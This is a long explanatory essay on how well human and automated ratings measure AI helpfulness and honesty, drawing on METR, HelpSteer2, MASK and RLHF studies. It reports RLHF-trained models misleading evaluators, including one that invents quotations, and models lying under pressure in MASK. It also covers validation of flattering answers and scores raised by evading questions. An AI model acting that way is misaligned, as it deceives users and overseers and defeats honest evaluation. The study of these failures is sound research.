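Two raters who read the same text and fill in the same form are using the same method, so they can make the same mistake, and their agreement isn't convergent evidence. A second measure is more useful if its errors have different causes. For example, the number of follow-up questions is misleading when users give up on an answer and ask nothing more, but that doesn't affect raters' scores.

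Criterion evidence requires a decision about what counts as help. Good eczema advice might reduce flare-ups, save a trip to the doctor or calm someone down that evening, and an answer can do well at reducing flare-ups but badly at calming someone down. The choice of measure made a large difference when the research organization METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers about AI tools. The median worker believed the tools had made them three times as fast but their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how the question was worded. METR had expected a gap because people use AI for tasks that weren't worth their time before, such as building a dashboard that adds little to a project.

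### How reliability limits validity

Random error in ratings limits how closely they can follow anything else. It adds to the variance of the ratings but not to their covariance with an outcome, provided the errors in the two are unrelated. The correlation between ratings X and an outcome Y is then:

r_XY = r_true × √(reliability of X × reliability of Y)

Here r_true is the correlation that would remain without measurement error. Since it can't exceed 1, the observed correlation can't exceed the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. If helpfulness ratings have a reliability of 0.80 and a measure of skin improvement has a reliability of 0.50, the ceiling is √0.40, or about 0.63.

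Low reliability therefore rules out high validity. The pooled reliability of one psychiatrist's ratings in Jafari and colleagues' study was 0.269, so those ratings couldn't correlate at more than 0.52 with patients' outcomes, even if the outcomes were measured perfectly. High reliability doesn't guarantee any validity, because r_true can still be zero or negative.

#### The same agreement with different validity

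Suppose each rating is the sum of three independent parts:

rating = helpfulness + shared bias + error

The shared bias is anything other than helpfulness that leads all raters to favor the same answers, such as a confident tone. Two sets of ratings can then have the same agreement for different reasons:

| | Mostly shared bias | No shared bias |
|---|---|---|
| Variance from helpfulness | 1 | 4 |
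| Variance from shared bias | 3 | 0 |
| Variance from error | 1 | 1 |
| Correlation between two raters | (1 + 3)/5 = 0.80 | 4/5 = 0.80 |
| Correlation of one rating with helpfulness | √(1/5) = 0.45 | √(4/5) = 0.89 |
| Correlation of a ten-rater average with helpfulness | √(1/4.1) = 0.49 | √(4/4.1) = 0.99 |

As in the earlier example of a shared preference for long answers, the bias raises agreement just as real helpfulness would. It also halves a single rating's correlation with helpfulness, from the ceiling of √0.80 (about 0.89) to about 0.45.

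To find out which column describes its data, a developer needs a measure that doesn't share the bias, such as how well people do after using the answers. The bias may also be correlated with helpfulness. For example, if confident answers are usually more helpful, ratings that reward confidence will predict helpfulness fairly well until a model starts to sound confident about everything.

### Whether helpfulness and correctness are two attributes

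Helpfulness and correctness ratings correlate at 0.943 in HelpSteer2, up from 0.853 in the first HelpSteer dataset. Wang and colleagues suggest that newer models write so coherently that whether an answer helps now depends on its accuracy. That is plausible, since a well-written answer that gives the wrong time in Singapore is no use to anyone. It is also encouraging that helpfulness correlates at only 0.06 with verbosity and 0.18 with complexity, since raters evidently didn't just give their overall opinion in answer to every question.

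A halo effect, in which a rater's overall impression influences ratings of specific qualities, could also produce the high correlation. Or "helpfulness" and "correctness" may mean nearly the same thing. HelpSteer's definition of correctness includes completeness, so a rater who notices that the eczema answer leaves out an important treatment has good reason to lower both ratings.

The correlation of 0.943 between average helpfulness and correctness ratings is some evidence that raters' errors on the two are related. If we treat the final kappas of 0.791 and 0.793 as the reliability of one rater, the Spearman-Brown formula gives about 0.92 for an average of three. Two such averages with unrelated errors couldn't correlate at more than 0.92, and with over 21,000 answers, chance can't explain the excess. A rater who overrates an answer's correctness therefore tends to overrate its helpfulness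 too, as we would expect from a halo effect when the same person gives both ratings.

But individual raters' halos can explain only a small part of the correlation. Of the variance in each average, about 92% is common to the raters and 8% is error, so:

0.943 ≈ 0.92 × (correlation of the common parts) + 0.08 × (correlation of the errors)

The common parts correlate at 0.94 even if the errors correlate perfectly, and they correlate perfectly if the errors correlate at 0.29. Either way, the raters as a group hardly distinguished between the two attributes. We can't tell from these ratings whether accuracy really makes answers more helpful, all the raters formed the same overall impression, or the definitions overlap.

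The increase in correlation from 0.853 to 0.943 doesn't settle the matter either, because averaging alone could account for all of it. The first dataset had one rater per answer, while HelpSteer2 averaged three. If the parts of the ratings that raters share correlate perfectly and the errors correlate at 0.29, single ratings in HelpSteer2 would correlate at 0.79 + 0.21 × 0.29, or 0.85, the same as in the first dataset. We can't confirm this explanation, because nobody can calculate rater agreement for the first dataset.

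A developer could learn more by having different people rate helpfulness and honesty. If the correlation fell well below 0.92, that would suggest that individual raters had let their impression of one attribute affect their rating of the other. The developer should also include answers that are strong on one attribute and weak on the other, such as an accurate history of eczema in reply to a request for treatments. If raters give that answer high marks for helpfulness, they are not judging helpfulness separately from honesty.

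### What people say they value and what they reward

In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) looked for hidden influences on ratings in PRISM, the dataset in which people scored answers during their own conversations. The 1,396 participants first stated how important seven attributes, including factuality, helpfulness and safety, were to them, then rated 29,347 answers from 21 models on a scale from 1 to 100. Several models answered each opening prompt, so the researchers could compare different answers to the same person's request.

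Length had the strongest association with ratings, although it wasn't included in the survey. An answer one standard deviation longer than the others got 5.56 more points. Lists and headings added 1.93 points for each standard deviation, while phrases of caution made almost no difference (0.05). HelpSteer2's correlation of 0.08 between helpfulness and the number of characters doesn't necessarily contradict this, because it mixes prompts that call for very different lengths. The PRISM answers were also short, with a median of 57 words, so a longer one was more likely to add something useful.

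Participants perceived longer answers as more factual and informative, but nobody independently checked whether they were. Participants may therefore have preferred longer answers because they shared a bias or because those answers were more helpful. Length and the other measured features leave most of the differences between ratings unexplained.

Whether participants appeared to reward what they said they valued depended on how Chen and colleagues measured each attribute. They first used features of the text, such as counting numbers and capitalized words as a sign of factual content. People who gave an attribute higher priority didn't clearly reward its textual feature more, with an average effect of 0.09 and a 95% interval from −0.08 to 0.25. The researchers then used other participants' impressions of each model, and the average effect was 0.93. People who cared more about factuality,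 for example, tended to favor models that others had found factual. When the researchers deliberately matched priorities with the wrong attributes, the average effect was −0.06.

This is modest convergent evidence that ratings reflect the qualities people have in mind. It also shows that it is risky to call ratings invalid because they don't follow a crude count of words. But the second measure also consists of impressions, and participants gave them only for the answers they had rated highest. The correlation between the models' scores on the seven attributes averaged 0.92, so a model that seemed creative usually seemed safe and factual too. After the researchers removed this general impression, the average effect fell to 0.29 but was still clearly above zero.

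Participants' comments were a better predictor of their preference for longer answers than their stated priorities were. Those who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ratings. For these people, at least, this weight partly reflected a preference they could describe, which an average over all raters would hide.

### Plans that people prefer and plans that help them

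*A Good Plan is Hard to Find* (Balepur, Shu and colleagues, 2025) directly compares the plans people choose with how well they do when following them. In the study, 126 people answered math and trivia questions using step-by-step plans. A language model had written two plans for each of the 300 questions. Most participants first chose the plan they thought would help them answer more quickly and accurately. They then followed a randomly assigned one of the two, with a calculator or a search tool and a three-minute limit.

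The team defined the more helpful plan as the one that led to more correct first answers and shorter times. Because different people followed each plan, the team used an item response model to adjust for their skill. The plan that most people preferred was also the more helpful one for 52.0% of the math questions and 55.7% of the trivia questions. Guessing would average 50% and, with 150 questions of each type, would usually fall between 42% and 58%.

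#### Noise in the outcome

The outcome data are noisy too, because only eight or nine people followed each plan on average. Suppose one plan leads to a correct answer 80% of the time and the other 70% of the time. With nine people per plan, accuracy alone would identify the better plan about 69% of the time, so even perfect judges would appear right only that often. Judges who were right 60% of the time would appear right 54% of the time, close to the observed results. Reliably showing that such judges do better than chance would take about 200 questions with perfect outcome data, but about 1,400 with data this noisy.

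Balepur and colleagues report a Fleiss' kappa of 1.0 for which plan in each pair was more helpful. This kappa measures agreement among five runs of the same statistical model on the same data. It shows that the calculation is stable, but a new group of users could still do better with the other plan.

A second analysis is less exposed to this problem because it pools many attempts and doesn't require anyone to decide which plan was better. It compares how people did when they were randomly assigned the plan they had chosen with how they did when assigned the plan they had rejected. Accuracy and speed rarely differed between the two cases. This result also counts against the idea that each person knows what works for them and only the majority vote is misleading.

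#### Why the preferred plan could fail

Some flaws appeared only when people used the plans. One plan for finding a notable work by the director Andrew Stanton was to look for his "major films", and another was to look for his "biggest box office hit". Users preferred the second, but five of them typed the phrase into the search tool and landed on an irrelevant page about the film *John Carter*. Users answered correctly 67% of the time with the second plan and 100% of the time with the first.

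People also preferred plans with fewer and shorter steps. In trivia, such plans tended to be more helpful, so the preference was partly justified. In math, none of the measured features predicted which plan would help.

The team also examined 100 failed attempts by people and an AI agent using the least helpful plans. In most of them, the steps were correct but the user carried them out badly. For example, one plan asked for the number of letters in "Jessica", and a user counted six instead of seven. A plan could therefore be correct without helping its user, whereas HelpSteer2's raters, who only read the answers, gave nearly identical scores for correctness and helpfulness.

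This was a hard test because people were choosing between two reasonable plans, both written by the same model and checked for quality by the researchers. Each participant also saw two pairs in which one plan was clearly wrong, and the researchers excluded only seven people for failing these or other attention checks. People can evidently spot a bad plan even if their preferences don't reliably favor the better of two good ones. People who followed the plans also did better than those who wrote their own, though the second group had chosen to work without help and may have differed in other ways.

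### Ratings of coding assistants

An earlier study compared helpfulness ratings with working speed. Mozannar, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *The RealHumanEval*, had 243 programmers, mostly students, work for 35 minutes on short coding tasks. Each had either no AI or one model, which suggested code as they typed or answered questions in a chat window. At the end, those with a model rated its helpfulness from 1 to 10. The models are now long out of date, but the comparison is still useful:

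| Model | Helpfulness rating | Change in time per task, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7b | 4.19 | 10 seconds slower |
| CodeLlama-34b | 3.3 | 64 seconds faster |
| GPT-3.5 | 5.09 | 78 seconds faster |

People without AI took an average of 400 seconds per task. The larger CodeLlama model got the lowest rating, although its users worked faster than those of the smaller one. In the chat version, they were 22.8% faster (95% interval 2.8% to 38.7%). Users complained that its typed suggestions ignored the surrounding code and that its chat replies were slow, taking about 10 seconds instead of 5. The time per task already included that wait, so the delay seems to have annoyed people more than it slowed them down.

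The abstract's conclusion that preferences "do not correlate" with performance is a strong claim to base on so few models. GPT-3.5 had the best rating and the largest time saving in the table, and only the two CodeLlama models change places when the models are ranked by time saved instead of by rating. GPT-4o, which the team added later and tested only as a chat assistant, was rated 6.9, against 6.3 for GPT-3.5's chat version, with no significant difference in speed. Programmers also rated chat assistants as much more helpful than autocomplete suggestions, although users of the two performed about equally well.

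A simpler measure, whether programmers kept the suggestions they accepted, came closer to the results. Programmers accepted 5% of the larger CodeLlama model's autocomplete suggestions, compared with 9% of the smaller one's, but they were more likely to leave the larger model's accepted suggestions in their code. Whether people keep using an answer may be better evidence of helpfulness than whether they like it at first.

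### Developers who felt faster

Programmers who used AI for much longer tasks also misjudged how much it had helped. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 tasks they needed to do, and a random draw decided whether they could use AI on each one.

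Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut the time per task by 24%. Afterwards, they believed it had cut the time by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when they could use AI, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39%. At these rates, a task that takes two hours without AI would take 96 minutes with it by the developers' estimate, but 143 minutes by the measured effect.

The developers' estimates resemble ideal helpfulness ratings because they came from people who had used the help for real work, although they didn't rate individual answers. Judging helpfulness is hard because it requires a comparison with the same task done without AI, which the person never saw. Randomly assigning tasks to be done with or without AI provides that comparison for a group of tasks. Someone who rates an answer to a stranger's question has even less information to judge by.

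Other people's opinions wouldn't have exposed the mistake. Economists predicted that AI would save 39% of the time, and machine learning experts predicted 38%. All the groups got the direction of the effect wrong, and measuring the outcome revealed this shared bias.

AI can help in ways other than saving time, though. One developer in a later METR experiment compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. If AI makes work less tiring, people can reasonably call it helpful even when it slows them down. But the developers in the first trial were estimating time, and their estimates were wrong.

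#### The follow-up experiment

Those findings come from a few experienced developers using the tools of early 2025. METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI reduced the time per task by 18% for the returning developers (95% interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase) and by 4% for the new ones (95% interval from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase).

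METR (2026) considers these estimates unreliable because enthusiasm for AI affected who took part and which tasks they submitted. Some developers refused to join because they would have to do half their tasks without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants held back tasks they didn't want to do unaided. The experiment therefore probably missed many of the tasks AI helps with most. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour may also have affected who joined. METR believes developers were probably faster with AI by early 2026. If so, their impression that AI sped them up had become correct, though they may still have misjudged by how much. A test of whether ratings predict outcomes can therefore go out of date when the tools change.

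Developers' expectations may also have helped predict which tasks AI would speed up. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalyzes the follow-up data and estimates a 12% speedup on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, compared with 6% overall. This is weak evidence because the data have the same selection problems. But it illustrates why a developer should check separately whether people judge the amount of help accurately and whether they rank tasks correctly. People can overestimate help on every task and still get the ranking right, which is enough to choose between two models.

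A newer design compares people using different AI models, so no one has to work without AI. In the pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants used one of two randomly assigned Anthropic models and had eight hours of active working time to speed up the same training script. Those with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast.

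A company could validate helpfulness ratings in the same way by having participants rate the answers as they work, then checking whether the model with the higher ratings also produces better results. It should compare the randomly assigned groups, not people within a group, because skilled people may finish sooner and also be harder to impress, which could make the most helpful answers appear to have the lowest ratings.

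## Checking honesty ratings against what the model holds true

A developer can compare helpfulness ratings with how well people do after using the answers. Those outcomes don't show whether an answer was honest, because a lie about the time in Singapore misleads the user in the same way as an honest mistake.

### Truth, honesty, calibration and perceived honesty

A statement is true if it fits the facts, and honest if it fits what the speaker holds true. Calibration is how well stated confidence matches accuracy. For example, a well-calibrated speaker is correct on about 90 of every 100 claims made with 90% confidence. Perceived honesty is how sincere a statement seems to a reader.

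Perfect calibration doesn't guarantee honesty. Suppose a model has 100% confidence in 50 claims, all of them correct, and 40% confidence in another 50, of which 20 are correct. If it reports 70% confidence in every claim, it is perfectly calibrated, because 70 of the 100 are correct, but it has misreported its confidence each time. A rater also can't check calibration from a single answer, because calibration is a property of many answers together.

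If the correct time in Singapore is 4 am, truth and honesty combine into four cases:

| The model says | The model holds true | Case | What a rater who knows the time can tell from the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It is 4 am" | 4 am | Honest and true | True |
| "It is 4 am" | 8 pm | Dishonest, but true by accident | True |
| "It is 8 pm" | 8 pm | Honest mistake | False |
| "It is 8 pm" | 4 am | Lie | False |

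When a model states the time, a rater who knows the time can tell whether the statement is true, but not whether it is honest, meaning that it matches what the model holds true. A rater who doesn't know the time can judge neither. The model may also hold nothing true about the time and state one anyway, which is neither a lie nor an honest report.

### What raters go by instead

Raters who check facts measure whether an answer is true, which can differ from whether the model believes it. Suppose a model gives 100 answers: 70 are honest and true, 5 are meant to be false but happen to be true, 15 are honest mistakes, and 10 are false answers the model knows are false. Raters who check facts perfectly and call every false answer dishonest will label 75 answers honest and 25 dishonest. They agree completely, so their kappa is 1. But 85 of the answers are honest, and the kappa between the ratings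 and actual honesty is 0.38. If a later version of the model corrects 10 of the 15 honest mistakes, its honesty score rises from 75% to 85%, although it is dishonest as often as before.

Tone, hedging and agreement with the rater's own beliefs are easier to judge than facts. Raters who all trust a confident voice will agree that confident answers are honest. If they all take "I may be wrong" as a sign of candour, a model can raise its ratings by adding the phrase to every answer. Raters who all wrongly believe that eczema is contagious will all distrust an answer that says it isn't. Like the shared bias in helpfulness ratings, these cues raise agreement without making the ratings a better measure of honesty.

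### Tone and hedging

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested how tone affects raters' judgments of accuracy. They had language models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, with hidden instructions to sound authoritative, as if very knowledgeable, or uncertain, as if unfamiliar with the topic. The confidence in these texts came from the instructions rather than the models' knowledge. Crowdworkers marked whether each text contained factual errors. The researchers carefully checked 300 examples themselves to estimate the true error rates.

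The crowdworkers missed factual errors, especially when the wording was assertive. Hedging led them to report more errors in the cautious texts than in texts written without any instruction about tone. But the researchers found fewer errors in the cautious texts, apparently because those texts were shorter and made fewer claims.

Ordinary agreement figures did little to reveal this. In an earlier experiment in the same study, crowdworkers' agreement on factual errors was 0.64 on Gwet's AC1, which Hosking and colleagues describe as good. AC1 corrects for chance agreement and, unlike kappa, can stay high when nearly all answers get the same label. The instructions told raters to judge facts regardless of the request, yet they reported more factual errors in texts that answered a different prompt, probably because of a halo effect.

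The researchers concede that their own checks are not strictly unbiased, since they could see the tone of each text and knew what they were testing. They also asked raters about errors, not sincerity, so the study is relevant to honesty ratings only if raters treat accuracy as a sign of honesty. Rated assertiveness correlated at 0.68 with rated quality, which could mean either that raters reward assertiveness or that good texts sound more assertive.

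The researchers suspected that training on human preferences makes models more assertive. Llama 2, which Meta trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than other models at the same rated quality. They called this result preliminary because the models differed in other ways too.

### When training exploits the cues

A year later, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compared the same models before and after such training. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers, who could consult the passage, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to judge whether a program worked, and could run their own tests.

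The researchers trained the reading model in two ways, once on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare models, and once on people's judgments of similar arguments:

| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
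| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. An error rate of 58.5% is worse than the 50% expected from guessing. Carelessness doesn't explain the errors, because evaluators earned a bonus for correct judgments and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540). In one answer to a reading question, the trained model invented quotations full of figures about the economic benefits of open-access publishing. The evaluator approved the answer and cited those figures as a reason.

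The programming results also show that evaluators agreed partly because they took the same shortcut, usually writing two or three simple tests of their own. Their judgments correlated at 0.63 with one another but at only 0.49 with whether the program was correct. If the record of correctness contains no error, correctness accounts for 0.49²/0.63, or about 38%, of the variation that evaluators shared. Approval correlated more strongly, at 0.59, with whether the program passed the two simplest tests.

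None of this shows that the models lied. Wen and colleagues compared raters' judgments with whether the answers were correct, and a model that argues well for an answer it holds true would produce the same figures. They also tried a probe, a detector that reads a model's internal activity. It had caught flawed programs almost perfectly in a model that other researchers had deliberately built to write them, but it did little better than chance here. They conclude that unintended misleading behavior differs from the kind researchers build in deliberately. The trained model may also have held its wrong answers true, or held them neither true nor false, in which case there was no lie for the probe to detect.

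The models were small and are now old, so the exact rates are out of date, but the mechanism doesn't depend on model size. Models trained on actual correctness misled evaluators far less often when their answers were wrong, which suggests that the flawed reward was the cause.

### Answers that side with the user

If raters reward agreement with their own beliefs, they should prefer answers that validate what the user said, even when the user is wrong. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, looked for this preference in three datasets. In HH-RLHF, from the AI company Anthropic, crowdworkers choose the more helpful answer as if they had written the request. In Chatbot Arena, people vote on answers to their own prompts. In Community Alignment, a project about differences in values, raters in five countries compare four answers at a time.

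A language model graded each answer on a seven-step scale from strongly challenging the user's claim to explicitly validating it, and labeled the claim itself as valid, invalid, contested and so on. The researchers then subtracted the share of pairs in which the preferred answer was less validating from the share in which it was more validating:

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
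|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 points | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for validation is weak and often strongest where agreeing is appropriate. That fits Community Alignment well and HH-RLHF fairly well. It fits Chatbot Arena less well, because the largest margin there among the kinds of claim the paper highlights is for invalid moral claims (+23.4). Some of these groups may contain little more than 100 pairs, which would make their margins uncertain by about 14 points either way. The +23.4 is therefore clearly above zero but not clearly above the +14.2 for valid factual claims.

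In Chatbot Arena, unlike the other two datasets, the person voting is the one who made the claim, which fits the idea that people reward agreement with themselves. But the datasets also differ in their prompts, models and instructions, and any of these could explain the contrast. The grader adds some error too. It matched the majority of three researchers on 275 of 299 examples, and two other graders found the same overall direction in all three datasets.

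For an honesty scale, the result means that raters' stake in a claim can affect their ratings, and that the size of the effect depends on who rates and what they rate. Votes aren't enough to tell whether a validating answer was flattery, because a model that tells users their unfounded claim is right may be saying what it holds true.

### Comparing statements with elicited beliefs

Separating lies from mistakes requires finding out how the model answers when it has no reason to lie. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) does this without honesty ratings, using 1,500 examples that are each about one fact anyone can check.

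Here is how it would work for the Singapore question:

1. A pressure prompt gives the model a reason to state a falsehood. For example, the model acts as a sales assistant for a company that offers phone support from Singapore, and a customer asks whether this is a convenient time to call. The model replies that it is 8 pm there.
2. Neutral prompts ask the model for the time in Singapore on three separate occasions. It says 4 am each time. If the fact has a yes-or-no form, two related questions follow.
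3. Another language model reads each response and extracts the time it commits to, or records that it commits to none.
4. A program compares the responses. The statement under pressure contradicts the neutral answers, so it counts as a lie. The neutral answers match the facts, so the model also counts as accurate.

If the model had said 8 pm in both settings, the test would have recorded an honest mistake.

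The ten leading models listed in the 2025 paper lied on between 26.6% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) and 63.0% (Grok 2) of examples. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). Raters who judged honesty by checking facts in neutral answers would have tended to favor the models trained with more computing power, which tended to lie more often.

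Ren and colleagues checked the automated steps by labeling 150 examples by hand, and their labels matched the automated results on 86.4% of them. They also asked GPT-4o, outside its assigned role, whether it had lied. Its replies matched the test results in 83.6% of cases, leaving out those where it had evaded the question. This second check gives weaker support, because a model can identify its earlier statement as false even if it didn't hold the statement false at the time.

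#### What the score leaves out

The honesty score is the percentage of examples on which the model doesn't lie, so evasive responses and missing beliefs count in its favor. Suppose model A is honest in 50 of 100 examples, lies in 40 and evades 10, while model B is honest in 20, lies in 30 and evades 50. Model B has the higher score, 70 to 60, but model A is honest in 56% of its definite statements and model B in 40%. Counting only definite statements has a drawback too, because each model would then be scored on a different set of examples. Publishing all three counts avoids having to choose between the two scores.

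The test also covers only explicit falsehoods. A model asked about side effects would pass if it listed the mild ones and left out the dangerous one. Ren and colleagues don't check whether the model intends to deceive. They write prompts in which a false statement would plausibly mislead somebody, but some openly ask for disinformation. A model that complies with those contributes to deception but isn't deceiving the person who asked.

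#### Current results

Scale Labs' *MASK* leaderboard uses 500 private examples. In October 2026, its honesty scores ran from about 42 to 96.3 out of 100. Claude Sonnet 4 with extended reasoning scored 95.3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 72.3, the November 2024 version of GPT-4o 60.1 and the March 2025 version of DeepSeek V3 44.5. The highest score was barely above the 96.1 that Scale AI's *MASK* page showed in September 2025, so the test has little room left to separate the best models. Evasive responses and missing beliefs made up roughly 25 to 35% of results, so a score of 96 can include many questions the model never clearly answered.

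Some developers equate deception with the rate of lying on MASK, as xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) does. The card reports that training the model to be honest lowered this rate. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) used a modified version of the test, and xAI lists a version called MASK-Rectified for Grok 4.6, so the rates don't form a single trend. Training against the behavior a test measures also makes the results harder to interpret, since a model could score better by evading more often or by recognizing prompts of this kind.

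The scores can affect release decisions. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that the coding model Grok Code Fast 1 had a dishonesty rate of 71.9%, above the company's own limit of 50%. xAI released it anyway, arguing that few people would use a coding model as a general assistant. That argument is about what the score is for, and it would need evidence that the model reports truthfully on its own coding work.

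### What "the model's belief" has to mean

Ren and colleagues define a model's belief as the answer it gives without pressure, provided that answer is consistent with the model's answers to related questions. This definition can be used without settling whether language models believe things as people do, but the answer given without pressure must still behave like a belief in several ways.

The model's answer has to be stable for a later statement to contradict it. The repeated questions test this imperfectly. A model that guesses at random on a yes-or-no question gives the same answer all three times in a quarter of cases. In a quarter of those, its answers to both related questions also fit by chance, so a guess passes for a belief in one case in 16. A model that gives one answer 90% of the time does not give the same answer all three times in 27% of cases, and the score then counts it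 as not lying.

The model also has to use the answer in other contexts. A model that holds that Paris is the capital of France should use that fact when someone asks for directions to the capital. Asking the two related questions is a short version of this check. Ren and colleagues found that larger models passed the consistency checks more often, so the notion of belief is more usable for them.

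A prompt that pressures a model to lie tests its honesty only if the prompt doesn't change what the model believes. If a prompt claims that new evidence has overturned a fact, a model that repeats the claim may have changed its view rather than lied. Ren and colleagues removed such prompts, but a model could still take a confident instruction as information about the situation.

Finally, MASK works only if the neutral answer is sincere, and the test can't establish that. Suppose a company trains its model to say a product is safe whenever anyone asks, but the model treats the product as unsafe when it drafts internal warnings. The model will say "safe" both under pressure and in reply to neutral questions, so MASK will record the statement as honest. Questions that seem unrelated to safety might expose the contradiction. A probe of the model's internal activity might too, if researchers had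 one that could detect lies they hadn't planted themselves.

### Raters with sources, time and several answers

A defender of honesty ratings could reply that hurried crowdworkers are a poor test, and that trained raters with sources, enough time and several answers from the same model would judge much better. Reasonable evidence supports part of this. In Hosking and colleagues' study, the researchers checked carefully and found errors that crowdworkers had missed. The reference answers for Wen and colleagues' reading task came from three to five people who read without a time limit. The timed evaluators also had the passage, but they had only three minutes, and a passage of about 5,000 tokens (some 3,750 words) takes around 15 minutes to read at normal speed.

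However, neither study varied the raters' training or time, so we can't tell from them how much either would help. Hosking and colleagues only suggest that trained and well-motivated raters might reduce the problem, and Wen and colleagues list evaluators' skill among the things they didn't study. More time alone may not be enough. One of the rewards was based on judgments of similar arguments by people who had no time limit, and training on those judgments still made wrong answers more convincing, though the reward model may have reproduced their judgments poorly.

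Training, time and sources help raters tell true statements from false ones, which they could already do. Showing them several answers can help more, depending on the answers. *Bridging the Gap* (2023), a survey of research on human feedback, warns that people who see only one text may overlook better alternatives and rate it too highly. Showing alternative answers to the same prompt addresses that problem, but only helps raters judge quality. To judge honesty, they need to see the same model's answers to the same question with and without a reason to lie.

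Ren and colleagues' 150 hand-labeled examples are the closest thing to evidence that people can do this, since the labels came from comparing such answers. But the 86.4% match is between people and the automated procedure, and both use the same definition of belief. If that definition fails, as it does for the model that always calls the product safe, both will give the same wrong label.

A developer can test its raters on cases where it controls the information the model is given. About 27% of the private MASK examples state the relevant fact in the model's instructions, so the developer doesn't need to ask what the model holds true. It could show one group of raters only the final answers and another group the instructions as well. The test should pair lies with honest mistakes that have the same wording, which the developer can produce by giving the model a wrong fact to repeat. Raters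 who see only the answers have no basis for scoring the two differently, however well they agree. If the second group does score them differently, its honesty ratings respond to what the model was told, and the developer can then check how often ordinary answers come with that much information.

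## What reward models and automated judges inherit from the ratings

People read only a small share of the answers that language models produce, and reward models and automated judges score the rest. Reward models learn from human ratings or choices, and developers usually validate automated judges by comparing them with human raters, so problems in the human judgments can carry over into both. The automated scores can still look more like measurements than human ratings do, because a reward model's score runs to several decimal places and is the same each time it scores the same answer.

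### How choices become a reward

The Bradley-Terry model gives each answer a positive strength. The chance that raters prefer answer A to answer B is A's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths, so an answer with a strength of 3 should win 75% of its comparisons with an answer whose strength is 1. The reward r is the natural logarithm of the strength. Writing each strength as e^r, and dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by A's strength, gives:

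P(A preferred to B) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

The developer looks for the rewards that make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. If the raters chose independently, the probability of all their choices is a product with one factor for each comparison. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum, and reversing the sign turns the search for the highest value into a search for the lowest. The result, which Lambert derives in the same way, is the training loss for one comparison:

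loss = −ln P(chosen preferred to rejected) = ln(1 + e^(−(r_chosen − r_rejected)))

Suppose 75 of 100 raters prefer A to B. The average loss is 0.69 if the two rewards are equal, 0.56 if A is 1.10 ahead and 0.63 if A is 2 ahead. The loss is lowest at 1.10 (ln 3) because the model then predicts a 75% chance that a rater prefers A. The 25 raters who chose B keep the gap from growing beyond that. If all 100 had chosen A, a larger gap would always reduce the loss, and the final gap would depend partly on when the developer stopped training. Lambert notes that developers usually stop after one pass through the data to keep the model from learning quirks of the training examples, which is called overfitting.

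### What zero and one unit of reward mean

The loss depends only on the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. Let c(x) be any number that depends on the prompt x, and add it to the reward of every answer to that prompt:

(r_A + c(x)) − (r_B + c(x)) = r_A − r_B

Adding a number c(x) to the score of every answer to prompt x leaves every prediction and every loss the same, because the number cancels when two answers to that prompt are compared. If a reward model gives an eczema answer a 3 and a travel plan a 1, nobody can conclude that the plan is worse, because no rater compared the two. Training produces a particular c(x) for each prompt, but the raters' choices don't determine it.

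A developer can still compare two language models by their average reward if both answered the same prompts, because c(x) cancels there too. But c(x) doesn't cancel if the models answered different prompts, or if the developer discards every answer with a reward below zero.

The unit of a reward model's score has meaning only in terms of preference. An answer that scores 1 unit higher than another has odds of about 2.7 to 1 of being preferred, because the Bradley-Terry model assumes a logistic curve.

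### When one score per answer is not enough

The assumption that each answer has a single score can fail, and a developer can test it by checking whether reward gaps add up, as with Thurstone's distances. If raters prefer A to B 75% of the time and B to C 75% of the time, each gap is ln 3. The gap between A and C should then be 2 ln 3, or ln 9, which means odds of 9 to 1, so raters should prefer A to C 90% of the time.

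If the true figure for A and C is 80%, no rewards for the three answers can reproduce the raters' choices. With 400 comparisons of each pair, random error would seldom bring the result for A and C below about 86%, so the test is practical for a few sets of answers. HelpSteer2-Preference can't be used for this test because it has only two answers to each prompt.

#### Three groups with circular preferences

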